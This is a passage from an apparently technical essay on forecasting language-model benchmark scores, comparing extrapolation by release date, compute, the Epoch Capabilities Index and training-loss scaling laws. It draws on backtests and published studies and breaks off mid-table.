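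A two-step forecast predicts the score of a typical model with the top Elo rating, which is slightly lower than the best score any model will get. A model with a slightly lower Elo may hold the record on a programming benchmark because it had extra training in programming. Two-step forecasts should therefore tend to be a little low for records on a single benchmark, especially where developers specialise. A direct fit doesn't have this problem because its data are the records themselves.

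### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. They split the 38 models into four groups by release date and predicted each group's results, after the first, from all the earlier groups. These expanding windows imitate a forecaster who gets more data as time passes. For PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and calculated the weights from the earlier models alone.

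They first tested the second step by itself, measuring how well each quantity predicts the scores of all the models in the later groups. The root-mean-square error was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date had the largest error, as one would expect when the test includes small, recent models like Llama-3.2-1B.

The picture changed when they tested the complete methods on frontier models alone.

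| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted PC-1 from release date, then predicted the score from PC-1, with a typical error of about 8 points. The same method with Elo in place of PC-1 came second. Both were more accurate than predicting the score directly from date. When the input was compute instead of date, adding PC-1 helped a little, and adding Elo made the forecast much worse.

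Pimpale and colleagues conclude that release date outperforms compute overall. Release date did better in the two-step methods, but compute did slightly better in the direct comparison, and all of these differences are based on little data. On MMLU-Pro, only four models in the later groups set a new record: Qwen1.5-32B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. The other benchmarks use the same 38 models, so they add less independent evidence than tests on separate sets of models would. With so few test points, one bad extrapolation could account for much of the 0.197, and the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is too small to show that PC-1 is better than Elo.

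All 38 models came out between March 2023 and September 2024, and some of the test windows last only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts, but their published forecasts run about two years ahead.

A more serious problem for the argument about secrecy is that all 38 models have published weights. The comparison needed parameter and token counts, so the models had to come from developers who disclose them. The backtest therefore shows that release dates can predict the performance of the best open model about as well as compute does, or better. It doesn't test closed models, for which the case for using dates is strongest.

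To forecast agent performance, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then scores from those ratings. This method had come second, but they chose it because Elo ratings were available for nearly all frontier models, while full sets of benchmark scores were not. They fitted it to 17 models on software repair, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The outcomes of these forecasts are a better test of the method than the backtest. The forecast intervals are wide because there was little data. The central estimate for when agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, the research benchmark, was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

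### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Extending a trend over many years requires a measure of ability that covers both old and new models, and no single benchmark does. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in March 2023, which left later models almost no room to improve. It scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. A principal component of several benchmarks' scores has the same problem if all the benchmarks are old.

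Ho and colleagues compare models tested on different benchmarks by fitting a sigmoid, score = σ(α(C − D)), to all the published scores at once. Each model gets one ability C, and each benchmark gets its own difficulty D and slope α. This works as long as enough models have scores on more than one benchmark.

Suppose, for example, that all the slopes are 1 and the difficulty of an easy benchmark is set at 0. Model A scores 88% on it, which puts A's ability at 2. A also scores 27% on a medium benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above A's ability, at 3. Model B never took the easy benchmark, but it scores 73% on the medium one, which puts B's ability at 4. B scores 12% on a hard benchmark, which therefore has a difficulty of 6. The forecaster can then estimate that A would score about 2% on the hard benchmark and B about 98% on the easy one, although nobody has run either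 evaluation.

The medium benchmark connects the other two because both models took it and neither scored close to 0 or 100%. Models that took two benchmarks are much less useful for comparing them when their scores are near those extremes. In a set of results that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five score at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but they are weak evidence of how much harder, so benchmarks of intermediate difficulty are needed to estimate the gap.

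Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such a model would do little to connect the benchmarks. They also had to choose a scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. They used WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, as the reference, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

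Saturation is then no longer a serious problem. Each benchmark places the models of its era, and models with results on both old and new benchmarks connect the eras. When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers can add a harder one and keep using the earlier results.

This calculation uses neither release dates nor compute. When Ho and colleagues plotted the ability of record-setting models against their release dates, it rose roughly in a straight line, at about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They repeated the fit 100 times with a random subset of the benchmarks and got a median of 0.54. This steady rise is probably the best evidence for extrapolating by date, because nothing in the method forces it.

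A single number per model doesn't capture everything about its performance. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. The errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", in much the same data.

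### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It combines 41 benchmarks and includes only models with results on at least four of them. Google DeepMind funded the original research and some of its staff took part, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

Epoch AI rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those models are about 0.84 apart on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, so one unit on that scale is worth roughly 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The index has no maximum. A 10-point gain is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the index, although the gain in score on any one benchmark depends on how steep that benchmark's S-curve is at the model's level of ability.

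The index can take the place of PC-1 or Elo in a two-step forecast. A forecaster extends the trend in the index to a future date, then uses a benchmark's fitted difficulty and slope to convert the index value into a score. Two models with the same index value can still score very differently. In the mathematics results, o3-mini at its medium setting and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both have an index value of 138.6, but they score 64% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI warns that the confidence band around its curve applies to the expected score at a given index value, and that individual models can fall outside it.

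Another difficulty is that new results can change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. It can also be unclear which models belong on the frontier. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 with 162.5 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, but the 90% interval for each extends about three points either way. To allow for this, Epoch AI resamples the data 500 times and recalculates the frontier and its trend each time.

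### Why a date can predict anything

The obvious objection to extrapolating by release date is that the passage of time doesn't itself raise scores. If every AI laboratory closed tomorrow, scores would stop rising.

Pimpale and colleagues use a model's release date as a proxy for growing compute and better algorithms, which may make it a better input than compute. A curve fitted to the compute of one model family leaves out the improvements that the next family will bring, so it tends to underestimate future capabilities. The release date reflects better algorithms, cleaner data and new kinds of post-training, so forecasters outside the company don't need to measure them.

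Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more training compute from that of better training recipes. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, then subtracted this effect from the progress of frontier models. This left about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year. If training compute stopped growing and everything else carried on, progress would therefore fall to a little over half its former rate. The 0.3 figure is a rough estimate, with a range from about 0.1 to 0.5, because it depends on a few models and the results differ between the families.

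A forecaster who has only dates wouldn't predict that slowdown. In the invented example, if Elo rises by 100 in the first year but only 50 in the second, the score after two years is 0.73 instead of 0.82, and the first year's results wouldn't show any sign of it.

Progress has already sped up once. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Over two years the difference is 16 points, most of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst moment to make a forecast, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models.

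Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on four measures of progress, including the index and METR's time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. It again uses expanding windows and focuses on predictions up to six months ahead. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But a forecaster in August 2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models, or known that the distinction would matter.

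Several curves that bend upwards also did well on those three measures, so Epoch AI declines to give a precise growth rate. This is a bigger problem for long forecasts, because two curves can be almost identical over six months and far apart after three years. One of the eight candidates, a hyperbola, rises to infinity at a finite date.

The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, although it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. A rate taken from a mathematics-heavy index could therefore overestimate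 progress in areas such as legal advice.

If the current line continues, the next model to set a record around 1 January 2027 should have an index value of about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That interval is about as wide as eight or nine months of progress. It allows for errors in the scores and the scatter of models around the line, but not for another change of pace. The forecast applies only to models that set a record on release, and the best score stays flat between records. On 27 August 2026, for example, the line stood at 165, while the best model in the data was still Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. Models that developers keep private are not counted.

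Forecasters can at least watch for a change in the rate of progress and refit. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two or three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, with progress rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2 for an acceleration.

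## The case for reading training losses

A company planning a large training run can make only a rough forecast for it from the trend in other developers' results. Unlike most outsiders, the company can also train a series of small models with the same recipe, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to the planned size. A second curve then converts the predicted loss into test scores, so the company has a forecast before it pays for the large run.

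Small models often do no better than guessing on tests, so their losses can show progress that their test scores don't, although the scores would be a more direct basis for a forecast. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 1% to the correct answer to a question and a larger model assigns it 5%, but both prefer a wrong answer. Accuracy doesn't change, because both models get the question wrong, but the loss on the correct answer falls from 4.61 to 3.00. Loss is also less noisy, because a developer can average it over millions of tokens. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% can easily score two percentage points too high or too low by chance.

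### Predicting the loss of a larger model

The simplest loss law uses only training compute, C:

L(C) = E + cC^(−γ).

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. The constants c and γ depend on the training recipe and the text.

Suppose, as an invented example, that E = 1.7 and γ = 0.05, and that a small model has a reducible loss of 0.6, for a total loss of 2.30. Using 1,000 times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or about 0.71, which lowers it to 0.425 and the total loss to 2.125.

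Because E is not known beforehand, the developer uses software to search for the values of E, c and γ that best fit the small models' losses. This takes at least three runs, and more if they are noisy. The developer can then subtract E from each loss and plot the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of compute. If the law holds, the points lie on a straight line with slope −γ, and the height of the line gives c.

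E is the hardest of the three to estimate, because no run has a loss close to it. In the invented example, a model with a thousandth of the small model's compute would have a loss of 2.548. A forecaster who had only those two runs and guessed that E was 1.6 would predict a loss of 2.117 for the large model instead of 2.125. This error is small, but it grows as the forecast extrapolates further. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) suspect that bad estimates of E explain many of the cases where their fits fail.

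A more detailed law separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Pimpale and colleagues used this formula to adjust their compute figures. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size (N), and the third is the loss from limited training data (D). To estimate the two terms separately, the developer has to vary N and D independently. If every small run used 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise together, and the developer could hardly distinguish their effects from the fit.

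Companies deliberately train some small models on extra text. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether loss stays predictable for such models. They fitted a scaling law to five models with between 11 million and 411 million parameters, four trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 320. They then used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 640 tokens per parameter, which took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss. The error was also 0.7% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

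### Choosing a recipe

Training losses can help a company choose between recipes for its next model, and this may be the main reason developers fit loss laws. Release dates can't help with that choice because they don't depend on how the model is trained.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the losses of smaller models to choose the size of a Llama 3 model. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. It chose its mixture of training data in a similar way, training several small models on each candidate mixture and using them to predict how a large model would perform on it.

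Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for the loss on a particular benchmark. Their "ladder" is a set of 16 small models, made by training four sizes on four amounts of data each. For every question, they measured the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, divided by its length. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the fitted law is

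L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, limited size accounts for about 0.2 of the loss and limited data for about 0.1. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute, but doubling the parameters would reduce the predicted loss roughly twice as much.

Testing only a small model can also lead developers to overestimate how much a change will help a larger one. Meta added the training problems from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, near the end of training. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's result on GSM8K's validation problems by 24%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

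### From loss to a test score

The second step needs a curve from loss to accuracy. To continue the invented example, take a test with four options per question and the curve

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(20 × (2.2 − L)).

The small model has a loss of 2.30 and an accuracy of 0.34. The large model has a predicted loss of 2.125 and should reach an accuracy of 0.86. If its actual loss is 2.145, its accuracy will be only 0.81. An error of less than 1% in the predicted loss would therefore make the predicted accuracy 5 points too high, and on the steepest part of the curve the same error would make it more than 7 points too high.

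The example also shows that the method needs some models that already do the task measurably better than chance. Models with a thousandth and a hundredth of the small model's compute would have losses of 2.55 and 2.46, a clear improvement, but accuracies of 25.1% and 25.5%, which only a very long test could distinguish from guessing. The developer can use these models to help fit the loss law, but not to find the loss at which accuracy starts to climb.

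Each of the three best-documented attempts had to deal with this. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks, using the curve

error = ε − k·e^(−gL),

where ε, k and g are fitted constants. They added a model with 1.4 billion parameters to the five small ones, which made the small runs about 11 times as expensive. Their prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was then within 0.05% of the actual error rate. When they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of this second fit, the miss grew to 10.64%.

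The largest of Meta's small runs used less than a three-thousandth of the target's compute, so Meta used its older Llama 2 models to fill in the upper part of the loss-to-accuracy curve. Those models had different training data and split text into tokens differently. Meta therefore assumed that the curve carries over from one model family to another, much as Ruan and colleagues do when they pool scores from many families.

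In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model usually sees all the options and must reply with a letter, which small models can't do. Bhagia and colleagues instead measured their ladder models' loss on the text of each option separately and took the option with the lowest loss as the answer. Small models beat chance in this format, so the 16 runs and their checkpoints supplied about 1,400 points for the curve.

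| Target model | Compute of the small runs | Compute of the target | Error on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, an open text collection | 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total | about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.05% of the average error rate over 17 tasks |
| Llama 3 405B | budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | a slight underestimate on ARC Challenge, with no figure |
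| OLMo 2 7B | 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.8 points on average over eight tasks |
| OLMo 2 13B | the same runs | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 points on average over eight tasks |

The first result looks far better than the others mostly because it is an average across tasks, so errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Gadre and colleagues' predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. For the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, their predicted error rate on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was off by 26%, and with two other training datasets it was off by about 80%. They also picked the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which a 154-million-parameter model had already beaten chance by 10 points. Other researchers have since studied these tasks individually.

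Bhagia and colleagues predicted performance on individual tasks, and their accuracy varied widely. On MMLU they missed by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 0.3 for the 13B model. On the harder version of ARC, a set of school science questions, they missed by 10.4 and 11.1 points. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more across its last ten checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target, so they could partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

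They also give examples of small errors in predicted loss becoming large errors in predicted score. One of their alternative measures of loss also takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, a model at 0.69 on this measure does no better than guessing, while one at 0.65 gets 83% right. For the 13B model, a 4.7% error in predicting this measure on the harder ARC questions led to a 19.5% error in predicted accuracy.

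The best loss to forecast from isn't settled. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on correct answers with ordinary validation loss on web text, the average error over the eight tasks fell to about 2 points for the 7B model and a little over 3 for the 13B model. They still recommend the task-specific loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because web text may have little in common with a new task. Either choice seems defensible, since the comparison covers only eight tasks and two closely related target models.

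The ladder can't predict scores in the usual format, where the model picks a letter. To predict those, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target models, up to about 50% of the way through training for the 7B model and 25% for the 13B model. This reduced the error on MMLU to 0.3 and 0.4 points, but by that point in training the developer has spent much of the money.

### GPT-4's forecasts

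The best-known forecasts of this kind come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the compute law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. The report's chart shows GPT-4's final loss almost exactly on the predicted curve, but the report does not give the size of the error.

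OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It skipped the second step and fitted

−(average of log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k),

where a problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that solve it, and α and k are positive constants. This law works only when every model in the fit solves every problem at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished, which makes this one of the few forecasts that hindsight could not have shaped. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that four of the other five did almost as well, while GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest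 group.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast some abilities across a thousandfold increase in compute. But models with the same average logarithm can have different scores. If one model solves two problems with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another solves both with a probability of 0.3, their average logarithms are the same, but the first would score 50% on average and the second 30%. The 15 hardest problems might also have been the most interesting ones for anyone preparing for dangerous capabilities.

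OpenAI also mentions a failure. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had performed worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Outsiders could not check the fits, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute and drew its charts with GPT-4's compute set to 1. OpenAI pledged to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. Meta disclosed more in 2024, including the compute of its small runs and of the target, but it published the forecast together with the result. The OLMo 2 work goes further and includes the fitted constants for all eight tasks.

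*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies a law like OpenAI's to GSM8K and counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The fitted exponent rises from 0.12 to 0.375 as the number of attempts increases, so forecasters can also adjust the number of attempts when they look for a predictable trend. Weak models that almost never succeed on the first try may still succeed once in many tries, which gives the fit some successes to use.

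### Learning the curve from open training runs

All these methods assume a formula, but Hu and colleagues argue that no simple formula can fit every task, because some scores rise steadily, some level off and some fall. They also argue that averaging the loss loses information, since two models can have the same average while one predicts common words better and the other predicts rare ones better. Their *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network of 19.5 million parameters.

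The network receives the latest checkpoint's token probabilities, the model's past accuracy on the task, and the amount of training between measurements. It predicts a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point in the run. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 open training runs, one for each combination of six model sizes and 24 datasets, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves over 66 tasks.

The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from average loss. The curve had an advantage in this test, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. A more flexible formula that allows for a break in the trend and an existing network trained on learning curves in general also did worse overall. The new network's 80% intervals contained the right answer 77.6% of the time.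 It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the standard curve and 50% for a coin toss.

However, most of this success comes from the accuracy history rather than the losses. Hu and colleagues trained another version that received only the accuracy history, and it achieved about 90% of the improvement over the standard curve. Token-level losses added the remaining 10%, and a version with the average loss did no better than accuracy alone. Token-level losses reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points on HellaSwag, but only from 2.11 to 2.02 on MMLU.

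The comparison with the standard curve is slightly uneven, because that curve ignores early accuracy in the run it is predicting. But the result weakens the claim that loss is the essential input. Early accuracy in the same run may be more useful, at least on tasks where the model already beats chance. Outsiders can't see early accuracy either, unless the developer publishes checkpoints.

Unlike the ladder, the method requires a fifth of the run to be complete, so a developer can use it to decide whether to continue the run but not whether to start it. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, not on coding or agent tasks.

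### Carrying a fit to another dataset

A loss law holds for one mixture of training data, and a developer who changes the mixture would normally have to fit a new one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for a way to translate the old law instead. They trained 528 models on six datasets, 88 on each, and paired models that had the same size and the same number of tokens but different data. The two losses in each pair followed

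L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁,

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and new datasets, E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants.

In a hypothetical example, the old dataset is web text with E₀ = 1.7, and the new one is code with E₁ = 0.9, K = 0.8 and κ = 1. A model size that gives a loss of 2.30 on web text would give 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.38 on code. In the real data, κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13, so the relation is close to a straight line. The relation held for models with 20 times the compute of any in the fit, and even between datasets with no code and one that was all code.

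With this relation and eight runs on a new dataset, the translated laws explained between 98.6% and 99.1% of the variation in loss, almost as much as laws fitted to all 88 runs. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%.

Similar relations connect the loss on training data to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, but these are noisier. Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the benchmark losses of a larger model trained on a new dataset, using an equally large model trained on the old one. When they started from the old dataset's training loss, the error was 1.6% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on the easier ARC questions. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, a simple curve that predicted loss from compute was slightly more accurate than either of their methods. These methods all predict loss, so the forecaster still has to convert loss to a score, and small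 errors in loss can become large errors in the score.

This lets a developer change its data using less compute, but the forecast still depends on the developer because somebody has to train the eight models on the new dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also caution that the relations may not hold after other changes, such as a different learning rate or batch size.

### What these forecasts cost

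Forecasting from training losses takes modest compute when the target models are small. Gadre and colleagues estimate that they used about 100 hours on an A100, a processor used for training, to fit the loss law and 1,000 hours to fit the curve from loss to task scores. These figures exclude a search over 435 small models to find good settings. The OLMo 2 ladder took about 19 times as much compute as the 1,000-hour fit.

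The small runs need more compute when the target model is larger. One per cent of Llama 3 405B's compute is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times what Meta used to train Llama-2-7B. A company paying for the full run can easily afford this, but few universities could. Using less compute for the small runs makes the forecast worse. When Bhagia and colleagues cut their ladder from 3.2% of the 7B model's compute to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They also tried the full ladder on a 32-billion-parameter model. The ladder used only 0.45% of that model's compute, and the errors were larger than for the two smaller targets.

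Even an outsider who could afford to train the small models would need the large model's data, architecture and training settings, because the small models have to share them. Companies that keep their models closed rarely have a reason to release these. An outsider could train small models with a different recipe, but there would be little reason to expect their losses to predict the closed model's. Gadre and colleagues found that their loss predictions often failed when they trained models on English text and measured loss on code.

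Even inside the company, the forecast covers only part of the training process. Gadre and colleagues didn't consider post-training, and Bhagia and colleagues predicted how the OLMo 2 models would perform before the final stage of pretraining. This may not have mattered much for exam questions in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. But a developer needs more than the pretraining loss to predict the more recent gains from post-training.

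## Does loss predict task performance better than scores do?

In most of the successful loss-based forecasts, a developer trained the small models and the large one with nearly the same recipe. Within one recipe, loss may well determine performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to get the same scores, even when they differed in size or amount of training text.

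But forecasters often need to compare recipes. A developer may need to know which of two collections of text will produce the better model, and an outsider comparing two companies' models is comparing everything the companies did differently. If two recipes can give the same loss but different scores, loss alone isn't enough for either comparison. Even if equal losses always meant equal scores, a forecaster would still have to predict the score at a loss no model has reached yet.

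### Tasks that don't follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had picked 17. For each one, they checked whether scores improved smoothly as loss fell, along a simple curve that a forecaster could extend. This happened on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to follow a clear curve, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell.

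The 39% figure is how often one kind of curve fits, and it doesn't measure how large the forecasting errors would be. A sudden S-shaped rise counts as irregular, although score-based methods routinely use S-shaped curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho also didn't try a score-based method on the same tasks. Their result is a good reason to distrust loss-based forecasts for single tasks, but it doesn't show that scores would predict performance on those tasks better.

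They also found a more serious problem with using loss to compare training recipes, which is that the result can depend on the validation text. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama. The two sets of training losses are averages over different text, so a fair comparison needs one validation text for both. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models did better when it was code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

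On HellaSwag, the two groups of models lay on the same curve when the validation text was C4, but on separate curves when it was code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without necessarily helping with conversation. There is no agreed rule for choosing the validation text, so two careful forecasters could reach opposite conclusions from the same models.

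Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues. Three of the ten tasks that the projects shared scaled differently:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend, while Gadre's did.
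- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and in how noisy they were.

A common reply to these findings is that many tasks look irregular only because the models are too small or too similar. The BoolQ case supports this reply, because Magnusson's models covered a narrow range of losses and the trend appeared once the range was wider. Other irregularities may come from noisy metrics or poor technique. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept part of this. They limit their conclusion to current practice, compare the situation to the time when neural networks were hard to train, and warn that the two projects may share unnoticed biases.

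Some evidence suggests that the accuracy of a loss law depends on how thoroughly researchers search for good training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried. With 4 or 16 combinations they couldn't fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

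Few researchers search this widely, so poorly tuned small models probably explain some of the failures. However, this experiment was about predicting loss. In a two-stage forecast, better tuning improves the first stage, from compute to loss, and gives the second stage, from loss to scores, cleaner data. But if scores don't follow a simple curve, better tuning won't make them do so.

### Why the wrong answers matter

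Some of the irregularity comes from how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that a model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one. The score therefore depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, while the loss on the correct answer does not.

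Suppose a test has two questions with four options each, and a developer gives it to one model early in training and again late.

| | Correct option | Wrong options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, question 1 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Right |
| Early, question 2 | 0.40 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | Right |
| Late, question 1 | 0.45 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 | Right |
| Late, question 2 | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 | Wrong |

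The average loss on the correct answers falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but accuracy also falls, from 100% to 50%. On question 2, the model has learned to rule out two wrong options but has moved most of their probability to a more plausible wrong one. A forecaster who saw only the loss would have predicted an improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly models' results correlated with their training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the harder ARC questions when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from a perfect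 answer, is smoother than accuracy but didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations. When probability shifts between two wrong options, the score changes only if one of them is close enough to overtake the correct option, and an average over all questions doesn't show which questions these are. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question. That looks difficult, because the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude even when the correct option had the same probability.

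The argument about averages seems a little too strong. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores closely from average losses on the correct answers, so the effect of the wrong options must sometimes change smoothly enough to forecast. The same method predicted scores on the harder ARC questions poorly, so a developer can't rely on it.

A model's score on an existing multiple-choice test already includes the effect of tempting wrong answers, so it may contain information about performance on a similar test that average loss doesn't. This advantage over loss is smaller for coding and agent tasks, which have no fixed list of options.

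### When the training text stays the same

The best evidence for loss comes from experiments that hold the pretraining data fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test what changes the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted the relation a lot. Changing the tokeniser, model size, context length or optimiser settings made little difference, as did replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba, which processes text very differently.

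Some of their models show both results. Each of these had about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average validation loss, Llama and Mamba | Average loss on correct answers, Llama and Mamba |
|---|---|---|
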